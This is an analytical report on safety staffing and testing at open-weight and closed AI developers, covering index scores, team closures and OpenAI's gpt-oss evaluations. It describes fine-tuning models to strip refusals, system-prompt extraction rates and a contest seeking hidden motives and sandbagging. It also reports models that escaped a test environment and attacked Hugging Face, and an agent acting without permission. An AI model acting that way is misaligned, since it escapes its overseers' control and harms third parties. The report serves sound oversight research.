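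Mistral also withholds information about its training data that auditors need. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, by the Stanford research centre CRFM, gives the company zero on every question about its training data. Mistral's stated policy, which also covers its open models, is that it does "not communicate on our training datasets". Auditors can therefore show that a Mistral model is biased, but neither they nor volunteers who want to repair it can search the training data for the cause.

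Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's international chief, gave the critics' reply in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*, contrasts his claim with the narrower position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Princen's claim is too broad if it means that any open model is more dangerous than any closed one, since a weak open model may do less harm than a powerful closed agent that escapes its test environment. The claim is more convincing if it compares open and closed releases of the same model, because an audit can reveal a flaw in downloaded copies but cannot fix it.

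### Why Mistral began with so little

Mistral built Mistral 7B in about three months, while it was still assembling its team. It had raised €105 million four weeks after the company's launch and only days after hiring its first employees, so it could have paid for safety testing before the release. Lack of time is a better explanation than lack of money, though Mistral set its own deadline.

Mensch's view of responsibility is probably an even better explanation. He thought a model should answer everything and that application makers should add the limits. A company that believes this will leave moderation out of its first model whether or not it expects volunteers to help. Mistral did hope for a community, which may have made the decision more comfortable. But that hope caused the decision only if Mistral would have done more safety work without it, and Mensch's statements suggest that the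 company wouldn't have.

Mistral's later actions also fit poorly with substitution. It kept publishing weights, so volunteers could still examine its models, but it also built its own moderation tools and arranged outside testing before releasing Large 4. Its total safety effort therefore almost certainly rose from a very low starting point, though whether it kept pace with the company's growth is unknown.

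Most of the additions were things that paying customers want. A bank, for example, needs to stop its chatbot from giving legal advice, and Mistral said it was developing its moderation tools with customers. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against misuse by strangers who download the weights. The main exception is the red-teaming of Large 4, which involved state authorities in examining hacking abilities that could harm people who have never dealt with Mistral.

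## Staffing figures and outside ratings

Public information about safety staff at Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and xAI is too limited to show whether staffing has risen or fallen since 2025. Much of it comes from a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reported ten or more technical safety staff, and Meta named two teams without giving their size. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, did not answer.

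In the index, developers that publish weights score far below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But reviewers mostly graded published policies, tests and research, and none of the 37 indicators measures staff numbers. A company could cut half its safety team and keep its score, or raise its score by publishing more without expanding the team.

### Safety headcounts

The institute asked each company to list the teams that focus mainly on technical safety research and to estimate how many full-time researchers and engineers each has. Companies were to count each person once, in their main team. The survey excludes policy staff and product privacy reviewers, so Meta's risk review organisation would not appear in it. The table shows the survey answers alongside the older figures for Meta.

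| Company | Date | Figure | Whom it covers | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July 2023 | More than 350 | People who attacked Llama 2 in testing | Includes contractors, some perhaps for only a few hours |
| Meta | October 2023 | About 25, down from nearly 40 | Responsible AI team | Press estimate, and much of the work was on fairness |
| Meta | Spring 2026 | None given | Two named safety and security teams | |
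| xAI | Mid-2025 | 4 | Three safety engineers and one person on product safety | Predates several departures |
| Z.ai | Late 2025 | 20 to 30 | Evaluation, safety and post-training teams | Probably includes people who do other work |
| Z.ai | Spring 2026 | 10 or more | "Safety Center", for product safety | Only a minimum |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | Spring 2026 | None in the survey | | Did not answer |

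Z.ai has given three different answers about its safety staffing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), under its former name Zhipu AI, it said the information was confidential. That winter it reported 20 to 30 people across three teams, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and in 2026 it reported ten or more people in one team.

Z.ai's figures don't establish that it halved its safety staff, because the larger figure included the post-training team. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, and much of that work makes the model more useful but has little to do with safety. If, for example, 12 of 25 people in the three teams worked on safety in 2025 and the Safety Center now has 15, the reported figure would have fallen from 25 to 15 while the number of safety staff rose from 12 to 15. Z.ai did not report its total AI staff with either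 answer, so the share working on safety can't be calculated.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they fine-tune a model on dangerous tasks before release to see how harmful an attacker could make it. In mid-2025 Z.ai told the institute that it had done this for biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion and politics. In 2026 it reported such tests in at most two areas, and the only one it listed for the institute covers deceptive behaviour and acting without human direction.

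This is the closest thing in the surveys to evidence that an open-weight developer reduced a particular kind of safety work. That kind of work is the most important for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it. However, the two answers concern different models, and Z.ai may have tested for biological and hacking risks in some other way. The institute also cannot check what companies tell it.

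The models have meanwhile become stronger. Soon after the survey closed, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI found its hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. Z.ai's survey answer came too early to show how it tested GLM-5.2. Its safety team may have had many more than ten people, but if it had only about ten, that would be small for such a capable model.

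Meta first answered the survey in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that Meta did not reply in mid-2025, and it did not reply that winter either. In its 2026 response, Meta named the two teams that later wrote its report on Muse Spark 1.1, but linked to its first Muse Spark safety report instead of giving a headcount. Anthropic and OpenAI also listed teams without sizes, and Z.ai was the only one of the five respondents to give a number.

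Meta's safety framework gives more detail about who makes the final decision, according to the Future of Life Institute. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk can ask for more tests or safeguards, but only the chief AI officer can approve a release. That officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the lab that builds the models, so someone with an interest in the launch settles disagreements between safety researchers and product managers. The institute's reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Such agreements can discourage former employees from describing how a team works, which makes it harder for outsiders to fill the gaps in official figures.

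Estimates from outside the companies also have problems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on an online forum, counts people who work on AI safety at many organisations. A reader objected that it included Google DeepMind but left out other developers with safety teams, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The author agreed to add more of them and explained that the counts for organisations doing non-technical work relied on guesses about what fraction of the staff focused on AI safety. Counting job advertisements or professional profiles would have similar problems. An advertisement shows that a company wanted to hire someone, not that it did, and profiles could miss people who make models refuse dangerous requests but call themselves engineers.

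### xAI's missing safety team

The only headcount from xAI is four people, reported in mid-2025. Three worked on both long-term research and practical improvements such as preventing jailbreaks, and the fourth worked on product safety. The winter edition has no staff figure for xAI, although the company returned the survey. By mid-2026, the institute's reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and recommended that xAI build a substantial one.

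News reports support that judgement. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led both research and safety, left in February 2026. The next day Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told staff that the company would have four core areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and software run by AI agents. Safety was not among them, though safety staff could have worked in any of the four. Musk also told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

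The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes one former employee as saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Another, the engineer Devin Kim, sued xAI in June 2026. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). No court has tested that claim, and people who left on bad terms may exaggerate. But both accounts are consistent with the index and with xAI's own tiny headcount.

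If xAI's safety effort did fall, reliance on volunteers is a poor explanation. The former employee quoted by The Decoder said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Someone with that view has little reason to want outsiders to add restrictions either. Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work.

### Counts of safety papers

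Published research is another rough measure of effort. The Future of Life Institute counted work released between 2023 and the end of May 2026 that could help prevent large-scale harm, such as studies on detecting deceptive models or measuring dangerous abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman of the project AI Lab Watch compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it and added companies. Anthropic had 46 publications, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28. Meta had nine, Alibaba four, and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral none.

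A company with a count of zero may still have safety staff. Z.ai has at least ten such staff but published nothing that qualified, probably because its Safety Center works on products. Staff who build filters or screen training data may never publish a paper about that work. The list also favours older companies, since Mistral and xAI were founded in 2023.

The count may also miss relevant work. It includes no Meta publications for 2023, but Meta published CyberSecEval that December. CyberSecEval tests whether models help with cyberattacks, which seems to fit the institute's definition. The compilers may have overlooked it or judged its risks too small. A few such decisions can noticeably change a total of nine.

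Meta's yearly figures are smaller still: five publications in 2024, one in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026. The drop in 2025 and the later rise may not reflect changes in effort, because two or three papers could easily have appeared a few months earlier or later. The gap between Meta's total of nine and Anthropic's 46 is much too large for timing to explain. Meta is a far bigger company, so it evidently gave this kind of research lower priority, or at least published less of it.

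### How the index grades companies

Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the 2026 index. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators range from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. Whole letter grades run from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F, one point apart, with plus and minus grades in between.

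If three reviewers gave a company D, D+ and C− in one area, its score there would be the average of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7, or about 1.33. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, so each area counts equally, even though information sharing has ten indicators and governance has only four. Within an area, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator.

The institute counted safety teams only indirectly in its ratings, listing them among its evidence on company culture, which is part of one indicator on how companies govern risk. Reviewers raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba slightly because they have dedicated safety teams, but both still received only a D− for their safety frameworks.

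| Developer | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 |

In summer 2026 the first three companies averaged 2.32. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged 0.77, about a point and a half lower.

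That calculation leaves out xAI because it fits neither group well. xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models but offers its newest ones only through its own services. The Future of Life Institute credits DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral with giving researchers deep access through open weights, and found no such access at xAI. Counting xAI in the closed group lowers that group's average to 1.90 and shrinks the gap to about 1.1 points. Counting it in the open group hardly changes the gap.

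Meta is also hard to classify. When the institute stopped collecting evidence, Meta's newest model was Muse Spark, which was closed, and Meta did not resume open releases until August. If companies are sorted strictly by their newest models at that date, Meta and xAI count as closed developers. The five closed developers then average 1.78 and the four open ones 0.64, again a gap of about 1.1. Closed developers score higher under every grouping, but the size of the gap depends on how Meta and xAI are classified.

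### How much of the gap comes from disclosure?

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. In *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (winter 2025), it had already attributed the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to "limited disclosure". A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing would score much like one that doesn't test them at all.

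The grades for each area roughly indicate how much this matters. The next table shows average scores for the same two groups, again without xAI, after converting the summer 2026 letter grades back into points. The averages are approximate because the letter grades are rounded.

| Area | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
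| Information sharing | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Governance | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Current harms | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Existential safety | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The gap is widest where companies must publish something to earn a grade. It is considerably narrower for current harms, where reviewers looked at models' results in outside tests and at incidents involving real users. Z.ai and Alibaba received a C− in that category, just below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received. Disclosure therefore probably explains a good part of the overall gap. But it can't explain all of it, because the five companies are still more than a point behind on current harms, and outsiders can run those tests without a company's cooperation.

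The existential safety score covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral lost marks partly because its leaders play down such risks, so a company can score badly for disagreeing with the panel. This does not explain the gap between the two groups, because no company did well on existential safety and leaving it out would widen the gap.

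Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models, and repeated its view that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need. Parts of the index do put open developers at a disadvantage. One indicator is whether a developer stops people from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, which nobody can guarantee once the weights are public. The survey also included an option for companies that could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours. Z.ai selected it, but can do this only for the copies it runs itself.

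Open developers also get credit in the index for publishing weights, which count as support for outside research. Much of what Mistral lacked has nothing to do with weights. It had no published safety framework, whereas Meta published its first one while its leading models were still open, and it did not answer the survey, though it could have.

### Age, size and country

The two groups differ in more than their release policies. Three of the five open-weight developers are Chinese, while none of the three leaders is. Mistral released its first model in 2023, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI had been doing safety research for years. All three leaders answered the survey, but only two of the open-weight developers, Meta and Z.ai, did. There are too few companies to separate these influences statistically.

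Comparing similar companies helps a little. Meta and Google DeepMind both have the resources of a giant American technology company, and their scores are 0.69 points apart, less than half the gap between the groups. Mistral and xAI are both startups from 2023, and both received failing scores. Age doesn't fully explain the scores, because Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and has the highest. Its founders made safety research a central purpose of the company, which probably matters more than its age. Size alone doesn't ensure a good score, since Alibaba is far larger than Anthropic but scored about a third as high.

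A developer's country can affect its outside ratings because both culture and law differ. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautions that it rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Chinese law already requires AI companies to assess a service's security before launch, label AI-generated content and keep records of training data. DeepSeek must have people who do this work, even though it publishes no safety framework. Western reviewers looking for voluntary policies could easily miss these staff.

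However, these duties mostly concern content and data. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 edition found no binding national rule in China on the most extreme risks of advanced AI, such as losing control of a model. A Chinese developer could have a large compliance department and nobody working on those risks.

### What changed between the two editions

The 2026 index has two new indicators in the area of current harms, covering serious safety incidents and military use. Two of the panel's eight reviewers also left and one joined, so small changes in the scores mean little.

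DeepSeek's drop from 1.02 to 0.47 is large, and the new indicators explain only a fraction of it. DeepSeek also lost marks for risk assessment, governance and information sharing, where the indicators stayed the same. Not answering the survey doesn't explain the drop either, because DeepSeek hadn't answered the earlier one. The summer 2025 scorecard in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* includes two failing scores, 0.62 and 0.37, which belonged to DeepSeek and Z.ai. DeepSeek's score therefore rose by at least 0.4 points in half a year and fell by 0.55 in the next, and its safety staffing is unlikely to have grown and shrunk that fast. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers in winter 2025 praised DeepSeek's employees for speaking more openly about the risks of advanced AI, which may have raised its grade temporarily.

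Meta's score rose by 0.22 points even though its grade for current harms fell. It gained in four areas after publishing a fuller safety framework and its reports on Muse Spark. Answering the survey also helped directly, because taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. In the same months, Meta dismissed about a tenth of its workforce, and nobody outside the company knows how the number of safety staff changed.

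Among companies in both editions, the average score of the four that publish weights (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek) fell from 1.06 to 0.89. The average for the three leaders fell from 2.35 to 2.32. The gap widened slightly, entirely because of the Chinese companies' scores, especially DeepSeek's.

### Money and access for outside researchers

A developer that planned to rely on outsiders for safety work would have good reason to support them. The Future of Life Institute looked for mentoring programmes, research grants and special access to models. It found no formal mentoring and no dedicated grants for safety research at Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an international fund for alignment research.

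Open-weight developers offer access to the models themselves. DeepSeek also publishes copies saved at intermediate stages of training, which show how a model's behaviour develops. Meta's bug bounties cover catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute reported in its winter 2025 edition that Z.ai let an outside evaluator publish its findings without prior approval.

The lack of grants is evidence against a deliberate plan to move safety work outside the company. It is weaker evidence against a looser reliance on volunteers, because a company might assume they will find problems for free and so see no need to pay anyone, inside or outside the company.

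### Safety teams in China

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all promised to do safety work themselves by signing the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, a Chinese industry pledge last updated in July 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's translation, the first commitment is to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and "establish specialized teams" to assess and manage risks within the company.

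The pledge doesn't specify how large a team should be, and one of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic". There is some evidence that two signatories have kept it. Z.ai has its Safety Center, and Alibaba has what the institute calls a "two-layered safety strategy", with one team for its Qwen models and a security team for the wider company.

Alibaba's arrangement shows why a single headcount can mislead. Counting only the Qwen team would miss people who protect the products built on its models, but counting the whole security team would include the many staff a large cloud company needs for work unrelated to AI. The index doesn't give the size of either group. It does credit Alibaba with reporting its models' tendency to misbehave more openly than its peers do, and with responding properly after an AI agent acted without permission, so someone at the company was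 evidently doing that work.

The index lists no safety team or headcount for DeepSeek, and the company's pledge is the only sign that it should have a team. DeepSeek might have a capable team that it never mentions. Without an earlier figure, there is also no basis for saying that DeepSeek cut safety staff.

Mistral signed a different pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Meta joined in 2024. Signatories promise to assign responsibility for safety and to provide "sufficient resources". Mistral, like the three Chinese companies, has not published a framework that would let outsiders judge whether it is keeping those promises.

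### What European regulators can ask to see

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than these pledges because a regulator can ask for the records. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the code's safety chapter must give the people responsible for serious risks appropriate staff, money and computing power, and access to information. They must also record their main safety decisions and the reasons for them, keep the documents for at least ten years, and show them to the EU's AI Office on request.

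These records might contain the direct evidence of substitution that is missing elsewhere, such as a manager citing outside testers to justify a smaller team. But the measures in the institute's summary set no minimum staffing level, so a company can argue that a team of five is appropriate. The public has no matching right to see the records.

The code also covers only companies that sign it, including Mistral but not Meta. In winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to sign, so they had not signed by then. It made no such recommendation to xAI, which suggests xAI had already accepted at least part of the code.

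American state laws require slightly more disclosure. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe how they govern safety, and Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent firm. The provisions listed by the Future of Life Institute do not require companies to publish how many people work on safety. In its framework, Meta promises its director of alignment and risk sufficient "human, financial, and computational resources" for the job, wording close to that of the European code, but it gives no figures for any of them.

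## Comparison with closed-model developers

Microsoft and OpenAI broke up safety and ethics teams between 2022 and 2026, much as Meta did, but both kept their leading models closed, so neither could have expected volunteers to inspect the weights. This makes open release a weaker explanation for Meta's cuts but doesn't rule it out, because companies can make the same cut for different reasons.

Closed-model developers serve as a rough control group. If publishing weights leads developers to cut safety staff, closed-model developers should cut less. If both groups cut about as much, the cause is more likely something they share, such as pressure to launch products quickly.

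OpenAI and Google have each published the weights of some models and kept others closed, which allows a second comparison, within each company. If reliance on outsiders reduces safety work, a company's open models should get less in-house testing than its closed ones.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's general AI principles. It had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. In October 2022, Microsoft reassigned most of the team, leaving about seven people. On 6 March 2023, it told those seven that it was eliminating their team, during layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

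Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting after the October reorganisation. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were putting "very very high" pressure on him to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. He said that much of the team would move because of that pressure, and that the work would continue inside the product teams. A year later, Meta gave a similar reason for dispersing its Responsible AI team.

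No comparable recording of a Meta manager has become public. Montgomery gave speed as the reason for the decision. He was speaking privately to the people it affected, so he had less reason than a press office would to make the explanation sound good.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company, and said its overall investment in this work was growing. But a former member of the ethics and society team said designers often could not see how the office's principles applied to their products. The team had filled that gap. Before the launch of Bing Image Creator, for example, it warned that the tool could imitate living artists and suggested blocking their names from prompts. Employees say Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names, while Microsoft says it changed the tool to address the team's concerns.

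### OpenAI's closures in 2024

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining 25 or so members, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024).

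About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. One of them said OpenAI never explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The team's managers could not plan around the figure, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused their requests for extra chips.

Most of these sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If the majority are right, the team lost resources partly because its leader had lost influence, which is unrelated to whether a developer's weights are open or closed. Leike gave a broader reason, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied by promising rigorous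 testing of the models then in development. Their reply also suggests a shift in strategy away from research on hypothetical future systems.

Many other safety researchers left without an announced cut. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that a former OpenAI researcher estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as a person) had left. Resignations can shrink a safety team as much as layoffs do if the company doesn't replace the people who leave, but the estimate doesn't show how many OpenAI replaced.

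In October OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the team's economic researchers would join the chief economist and the others would be "distributed among other teams". Meyer (2024) noted in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage did not specify which teams.

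Teams led by Brundage had also started OpenAI's outside red-teaming programme. A company that wanted to rely more on outsiders would have reason to protect the employees who ran such a programme. But others at OpenAI may have been running it by the time Brundage left.

### Reorganisations at OpenAI in 2026

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven members elsewhere. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity.

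OpenAI made a larger change in July, when it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Critics objected that the safety staff would have less power to delay a product, much as Meta's critics had in 2023.

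At the end of that month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Its spokesperson told TNW that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times had described a similar division of the work among senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job, so the dispute is mostly about whether those people still form a team.

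Brockman said the restructuring would integrate research, safety and model development more deeply, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The timing drew criticism because OpenAI had recently disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. But in early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold. Some part of the company could still restrain a model after the reorganisation, though OpenAI did not say who made the decision.

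Individual departures also continued. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics had left after less than a year and that Sandhini Agarwal, who previously led safety teams, left in July.

These cases are less clear-cut than the ones from 2024 because OpenAI had published open-weight models in August 2025. But its most powerful models were still closed, and outsiders could not take over the Preparedness team's work on them before release. OpenAI had also launched a fellowship in April 2026 for outside researchers to do independent safety work. A company can thus promote outside help and rearrange its safety staff within a few months of each other even when its leading models are closed.

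### The closures side by side

| Date | Company and team | People affected | Dismissed or moved? | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Most were to move | None |
| October 2022 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Most of a team that once had 30 | Mostly moved | Speed, and work closer to products |
| March 2023 | Microsoft, rest of the same team | About 7 | Dismissed | Part of wider layoffs |
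| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | About 25 | Moved | Work closer to products |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | About 25 | Moved | None reported |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Unknown | Moved | None reported |
| October 2025 | Meta, product risk reviewers | More than 100 | Dismissed | Automation |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | 7 | Moved | Unclear |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness (closure disputed) | Unknown | Apparently moved | Closer integration with research |
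| October 2026 | Meta, Virtue AI group | Undisclosed | Dismissed | Clashing work styles |

Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all broke up safety teams, moved safety staff closer to the people building products or models, and defended the moves in similar terms. Meta stands out for dismissals, since the only confirmed ones at the other two companies are about seven at Microsoft. But most of the people Meta dismissed were product risk reviewers, so a fair comparison would need figures for the same kind of reviewer at Microsoft and OpenAI.

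The table can't be used to calculate a rate of closures, because that would require knowing how many safety teams each company had, and OpenAI kept creating new ones. Two rows of the table may also cover some of the same work. Brundage wrote that some of AGI Readiness's projects would pass to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI closed 16 months after creating it.

There is also no agreed definition of a safety team. In July TNW listed Mission Alignment among the safety teams that OpenAI had disbanded and called it Superalignment's successor. A few weeks later it described Preparedness as the third safety structure OpenAI had dismantled, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and left out Mission Alignment. OpenAI closed either three or four safety teams, depending on whether promoting the company's mission counts as safety work.

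The choice of companies is a more serious weakness. Microsoft and OpenAI are in the table because their team closures made the news, often through leaked recordings or anonymous employees. A company whose staff don't talk to reporters could have closed just as many teams without anyone noticing, and a company that kept all its teams would not have made the news. A better test would choose the companies first and then examine each one's history. The search for 2026 cases covered only OpenAI and Meta.

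Google is the most important company missing from the table. In 2020 it fired Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, after she published a paper critical of large language models, and several leaders of her department then left, according to Platformer. That was a dispute over research, and no team was reported to have closed. The search did not cover Google's later reorganisations, so the omission is not evidence that the company kept its safety teams intact.

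### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI used both internal and outside safety work for its open-weight release of August 2025. It had delayed the release in July for more safety testing, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Its staff wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how they found out. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. They then did that training themselves, in two steps:

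1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none.
2. They trained one version to do better at biology, with the help of a web browser, and another at hacking exercises.

On one written test about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have seen the refusals but not how well the model could answer. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

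Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "high" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "high" level in biology or hacking, even after the harmful training.

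Few volunteers could have done this work, because the researchers used OpenAI's own training software, had access to a nearly finished model before its release, and knew what was in its training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology material in that data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Someone with only the weights could not have discovered that the reduction had made little difference.

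METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang checked the method as outside reviewers. OpenAI gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. In response, it added training data on laboratory procedures, built a new test and replaced an outdated one on viruses. SecureBio also worked with OpenAI on a separate set of biology tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3.

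As at Meta, outside help created more work for employees. OpenAI also chose which recommendations to follow, and its own advisory group made the final assessment. The reviewers could improve the evidence but not block the release. Özcan and colleagues object that the decision to release rested on OpenAI's internal rules, with no outside oversight.

OpenAI held its prize contest later, when people could already download the models. Contestants looked for flaws such as hidden motives or deliberately poor performance on tests, and OpenAI expected each discovery to become a test it could reuse. Weedon criticised the contest for paying less attention to familiar harms, including misinformation and child sexual abuse material. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have since appeared, according to Özcan and colleagues, much as OpenAI had anticipated in its first training step.

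OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024, then published weights and praised outside testers in 2025. A critic could liken this sequence to the charge against Meta, but OpenAI closed Superalignment 15 months before the release, and the outside testing contest did not replace either team's work. Superalignment studied how to control future AI and AGI Readiness advised on policy, while contestants looked for flaws in two finished models.

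OpenAI's two open models got at least as much safety testing as o4-mini, a comparable closed model. OpenAI ran many of the same tests on all three, covering harmful content and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules, and the open models did about as well as o4-mini on most of them. OpenAI then added a test in which it trained an open model to be harmful, because anyone could modify the weights.

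In OpenAI's own tests, its open models did worse than o4-mini at protecting the system prompt, which businesses use to control a chatbot. When users tried to extract it, gpt-oss-120b kept it hidden 83% of the time and o4-mini 99%. OpenAI warned that businesses might therefore be less able to prevent misuse by adding instructions. It left the fix to them, pointing out that they could train the model further to resist attacks.

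### Similar models from DeepSeek and Alibaba

Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. The two companies may have tested their models privately, but outsiders had no equivalent to OpenAI's account of how it had measured the worst case for its model.

All three companies published weights, so openness alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI could reuse its existing framework for catastrophic risks and the tests developed for its closed models. An open-weight developer with a large closed business may therefore test more thoroughly than one without.

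Less cautious developers can also affect the decisions of more cautious ones. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by arguing that it would add little to the biological abilities already available in open models. Its researchers first compared gpt-oss with a DeepSeek model, then added Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and another Chinese model, Kimi K2, when those came out during testing. Each release made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance. Özcan and colleagues call this standard "a moving target". If one developer releases a dangerous model after little testing, the next can truthfully report that its own model adds little further risk.

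### Google's Gemma

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its main Gemini models closed, so it could provide a second comparison within one company. The evidence on testing is very limited. Wallace and colleagues cite Gemma's 2024 technical report as an example of estimating harm by how often a model refuses unsafe requests. They criticise that approach for examining only the released version.

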